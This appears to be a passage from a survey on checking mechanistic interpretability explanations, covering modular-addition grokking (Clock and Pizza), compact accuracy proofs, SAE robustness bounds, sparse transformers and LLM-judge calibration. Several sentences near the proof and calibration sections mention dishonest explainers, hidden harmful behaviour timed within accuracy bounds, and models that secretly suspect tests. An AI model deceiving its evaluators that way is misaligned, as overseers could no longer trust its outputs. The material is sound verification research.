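Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It quickly memorised the training sums, but it started to get nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

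The trained network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Let w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The number a then sits at the angle wa, and the network stores it as the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). To add b, it has to rotate this point by the angle wb.

The formula for the rotation follows from what happens to two simple points. Rotating by wb moves (1, 0) to (cos(wb), sin(wb)) and (0, 1) to (−sin(wb), cos(wb)). The point for a is cos(wa) times the first plus sin(wa) times the second, so it moves to the same combination of the rotated points. Its new angle is w(a + b), which gives

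cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The attention heads and neurons compute these products. The output weights then score every possible answer c by rotating back by wc:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, because adding full turns to an angle doesn't change its cosine.

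The same method works with a smaller modulus. Take 4 + 5 modulo 6, with k = 1, so that neighbouring numbers are 60° apart. The number 4 is at (−0.5, −0.87) and 5 is at (0.5, −0.87). The formulas give a cosine of −0.25 − 0.75 = −1 and a sine of −0.43 + 0.43 = 0. The scores are therefore −cos(60° × c):

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

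The highest score belongs to 3, which is the remainder of 9 divided by 6.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998, almost as much as the right one, which scores 1. To separate them more clearly, the network adds the scores from five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each value arranges the numbers in a different order around the circle, so each has different near misses, and only the right answer scores 1 on all five.

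### Comparing the formula with the network

The formula predicts what each part of the network should contain, and Nanda and colleagues checked these predictions one by one.

| Part of the network | Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Waves with only a few frequencies | Six frequencies of noticeable size, five of which later parts use |
| Weights from neurons to output | Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency | What remains after removing them is under 0.55% of the total size |
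| Neuron activations along those directions | Multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | 93% to 98% of the variance explained |
| Single neurons | Products of sines and cosines at one frequency | More than 85% of the variance explained for 433 of the 512 neurons |
| Output scores | A weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) | 95% of the variance explained |

They then altered the network. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output substantially worsened performance, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neuron activations, the loss rose from nearly zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

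The weights, activations and ablations agree, which makes this one of the best-supported explanations of a trained network, and no language model had to grade the evidence. The formula is still only approximate. About 15% of the neurons fit it less well, and the network's answers improve slightly when everything outside the formula is removed, so the network also does something the formula omits.

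The explanation also accounted for how the network learned. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from earlier versions of the network from the same training run. Removing them increased the loss on the training sums starting at about 1,400 passes, so the network had already begun to rely on the circle by then. Its performance on new sums improved suddenly only at about 9,400 passes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes grokking as the setting where this kind of measure has been demonstrated most completely. However, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions. Someone watching the training as it happened would not have known which five frequencies to remove.

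### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. They call the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both place the numbers on a circle, but the Clock multiplies their coordinates, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers.

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. In the example with modulus 6, the pairs 4 + 5 and 1 + 2 both give 3, and their midpoints, (0, −0.87) and (0, 0.87), are on the same vertical line. The network finds the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock relies on attention for its multiplication.

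The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 0 + 3, 1 + 4 and 2 + 5 have different answers modulo 6, but all three midpoints are exactly at the centre. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but nearly opposite pairs still have midpoints close to the centre. This weakness appears in the formulas for the scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

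In a Pizza network, the score of the right answer should therefore depend on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention weights.

| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of small changes to a and to b (1 means identical) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Variation in the right answer's score that remains among pairs the same distance apart (0 means none) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
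| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

The first network fits the Clock and the second fits the Pizza. For each of the second network's main circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the output scores. The Clock formula still explained 75%, because the two formulas differ only by a factor between 0 and 1. A researcher who had tested only the Clock might have taken the circles and the 75% as evidence that it was roughly right. Comparing it with the Pizza formula made the error clear.

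The Clock and the Pizza together don't account for most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and at most 12% did at any depth from two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other arrangements, such as lines and three-dimensional curves, for later study. Some networks with circles may combine the two algorithms. Whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza depended on its width and on how much it could use attention. A mechanism verified by hand in one network is therefore only a hypothesis about another, even if both learned the same task perfectly. But once people understood the two algorithms, they could sort further networks automatically with measurements like those in the table.

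### Compact proofs

An explanation that accounts for 95% of the variance doesn't limit how large an error the remaining 5% could cause on some inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, addressed this by using explanations to prove lower bounds on accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives, relative to the others, by about 3.4.

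Running the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs proves its exact accuracy without any explanation of how it works, but takes a huge number of steps. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that some inputs don't need checking. Attention produces a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on a sequence that mixes them. For (12, 40, 7, 25), it is enough to check sequences such as (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25), which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

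Each proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every network of this type,

C(network) ≤ true accuracy

Running C on a particular network then gives a proved bound, and the number of operations it takes is a good approximation of the proof's length. Wherever the explanation omits something, C must assume the value that lowers the network's performance most. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. Unlike replacing activations with an average or a random sample, it never makes an explanation look better because errors happen to cancel.

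| Proof | What it uses | Average proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | Attention is a weighted average, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends mainly on the size of a number, so small numbers can share one worst case | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | The same, but with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

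The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five points. The shorter proofs lose much more, because they rely on simplifications that are only approximately true of the network.

The last two rows show how better reasoning can tighten a bound without making the proof longer. Suppose that two parts of a network contribute 10 and 0 on some inputs and 0 and 10 on others. Their total is always 10, but adding each part's minimum gives a lower bound of 0. The refinement first separates out the variation that the parts share, which removes much of this gap.

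Gross and colleagues also compared networks by applying the same type of proof to each. One simplification treats attention as depending on a single direction, which represents the size of a number. The bounds were tighter for networks where this simplification was more accurate. A bound's tightness can therefore help grade an explanation, provided the proofs have similar lengths.

### Why the proofs don't yet scale

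The main obstacle is that small errors add up in a worst-case calculation. If each of 100 errors is randomly +1 or −1, their total is typically about 10 in either direction, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for 100. In Gross and colleagues' networks, simplifying each of the matrices behind the attention pattern introduced only small errors, but the worst possible combination of them was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, which made the bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest arguments about the typical case instead, but these would give up the guarantee.

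People also had to write a new proof for each task and model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) describes a way to avoid this by turning any crosscoder into a proof about the model it was trained on. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the researchers added a training penalty so that one feature would dominate at each neuron. Keeping only that feature then preserved 63% of the performance of the crosscoder's full reconstruction, up from 10% without the penalty. The method gives meaningful bounds for single neuron blocks, but not yet for a whole model.

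Other researchers have proved narrower claims about larger models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked how far an SAE's reconstruction can stray from the real activation when someone replaces words with synonyms. They defined a region of activations that covers the reworded sentences and searched for the smallest δ for which they could prove that

|hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ for every activation h in the region and every entry i

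Training an SAE for GPT-2 with this test in mind lowered the proved bound by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee for only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features that the feature would remain among the strongest after rewording. GPT-2 itself may be part of the problem, since replacing a single word changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences they tested this way. Their verifier handles one layer at a time, because following the region through the whole model is still too difficult. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends findings about attention, such as which tokens receive the most weight, from one input to a bounded set of variations on it.

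### What a proof leaves open

A formal proof can be checked step by step by a program, and the result is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of a mechanism, whatever method produced it. This makes proofs attractive when the explainer might share the judge's blind spots or be dishonest, since neither problem can make an invalid step valid. (Gross and colleagues present their general argument as ordinary mathematics, so someone would have to rewrite it in a formal language before software could check it.)

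But a valid proof may be about the wrong property. The theorems in the table only bound a network's accuracy. They don't show that it attends to the largest number and copies it, and the tightest bound comes from brute force, which uses no explanation. The mechanism is supported less directly, by the fact that assuming it makes a much shorter proof possible. A bound on average accuracy also permits rare failures. Even the cubic proof's 95.3% would allow nearly 800,000 wrong answers, and someone hiding a harmful behaviour could choose when they occur.

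Ladner and Althoff point out that an SAE's stability under rewording isn't enough on its own. An SAE in which the same harmless-looking features were always active would be perfectly stable, however dangerous the model was. They therefore also require the SAE to stay close to the model's activations. Meeting both requirements still doesn't show that a feature's label is right, and language models usually write the labels.

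A theorem about deception would be even harder to state, because "the answer misleads the user" has no exact definition, unlike "the output is the largest of four numbers". If a language model decided which answers counted as misleading, the theorem would depend on the model's judgment even if every step of the proof were correct.

### Training networks that are easier to check

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make checking by hand easier by changing how the network is trained. Their team at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has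 few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

To compare sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still perform it well when every other component's activation was replaced with its average over ordinary training text (mean ablation). At the same level of task performance, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

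The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. Its steps are simple enough to follow by hand:

1. In the first neuron block, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the end of the string attends back to the opening mark.
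3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value and copies it to the end of the string.
4. A positive value leads the model to close with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one.

The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits and checked their descriptions with activation patching. They also used one description to predict mistakes. In the circuit that determines how many brackets should close a list, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this average and make a nested list look like a flat one. The full model and dense models of similar ability did make this mistake. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers derived the failure from the circuit and anyone can check the model's output. The explanation also passes a test suggested by Shlegeris, which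 is whether it helps people find such inputs.

The circuits do less well on causal scrubbing, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits are not fully faithful by that standard. The circuits withstood swaps between supposedly equivalent activations for only some tasks. In early experiments, random replacements for supposedly irrelevant activations also disrupted the circuits much more than averages did, so the team used mean ablation.

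They argue that the compromise is not too serious, because unnatural averages should hurt a circuit more often than they help it. They also found that removing a circuit severely damaged the full model's performance on the task. Their averages come from general code, so they remove more information than the averages in the IOI study, which came from sentences with the same wording. But an average still hides variation that might break the circuit. The sixteen-fold difference therefore applies to circuits that pass mean ablation, and the advantage of sparse models could be larger or smaller under a stricter test.

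Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the frontier. The team has so far struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. As an alternative, it trained small sparse models alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When the team changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. This early result suggests that a sparse model could help explain a dense one, although the translation would also need checking.

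### Human ratings

Researchers will never spend even a day studying most components of a large model. A faster approach is to have people rate a sample and use their ratings to check a language-model judge. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this with a task that doesn't require anyone to write or read a label. The rater sees five short texts. Four activate an SAE feature about equally strongly, and the rater has to find the fifth, the intruder, which doesn't activate it at all. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

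The correct answer comes from the activations, so the raters' accuracy is a measurement even if the raters are language models. It shows whether a rater can see a pattern in what activates the feature, but not whether the rater could describe the pattern correctly or whether the target model uses the feature.

Across 56 features from a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four texts activated the feature most strongly. Their accuracy was over 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Paulo and Belrose then gave the task to five language models and compared the accuracy for each feature.

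| Correlation with | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gemini Flash 2.0 | QwQ 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | – | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Claude and the human raters mostly agreed about which features were easy, and people usually found them easier than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that language models aren't relying on patterns that people can't see.

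They also tested a faster score that uses a small text-embedding model to check whether the texts that activate a feature resemble one another. Its correlation with human accuracy was only 0.48, probably because the embedding model gave too little weight to the particular words on which the feature was active. A score that avoids a large language model's judgment can therefore match people's judgments less closely than one that uses it.

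The four larger models agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.91, more than any of them agreed with people. This could reflect shared errors, or noise in the human scores. People saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature, while the models saw 100. With 15 sets and an accuracy of 65%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

The human ratings have other weaknesses. The raters were the researchers themselves, who knew how SAE features tend to behave. They could also learn from seeing a feature more than once, while the models started afresh each time. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, so Claude would have looked like a considerably better or worse judge depending on whose scores the researchers used.

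### Calibrating a judge on easy cases

Comparing a language model's judgments with people's can't reveal mistakes that both make. An intruder usually differs from the other texts in several ways, so a rater can find it without knowing exactly what activates the feature. If a feature responds to "bank" only in texts about rivers, a rater who thinks it responds to every "bank" will still pick out a text about cooking as the intruder. People also make mistakes when they have more time, as the disputed "previous-token head" in a published circuit shows. Before Zhong and colleagues described the Pizza algorithm, an expert and a language model might both have accepted the Clock algorithm as the explanation for every addition network whose embeddings form circles.

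Calibration also depends on the sample. In an invented example, a judge agrees with people on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. Its overall agreement is 91.5% on a sample with nine easy cases for every hard one, but only 63.5% in an audit with nine hard cases for every easy one. A high correlation can hide the same problem, because it may come mainly from separating obvious features from hopeless ones. The judge could still be unreliable on the features in between, where researchers most need help.

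Reporting agreement separately for easy and hard cases would help, but the comparison means little unless people know the answers. People are most likely to know the answers for simple features and small circuits. When the claim is that a model secretly suspects a test, two people and a judge may agree only because the story is plausible. Harder calibration cases therefore need answers from another source, such as a planted circuit or an experiment that has already been run. The Pizza network would make a good test case because the correct answer, given only its circles and its perfect accuracy, is that the evidence doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.
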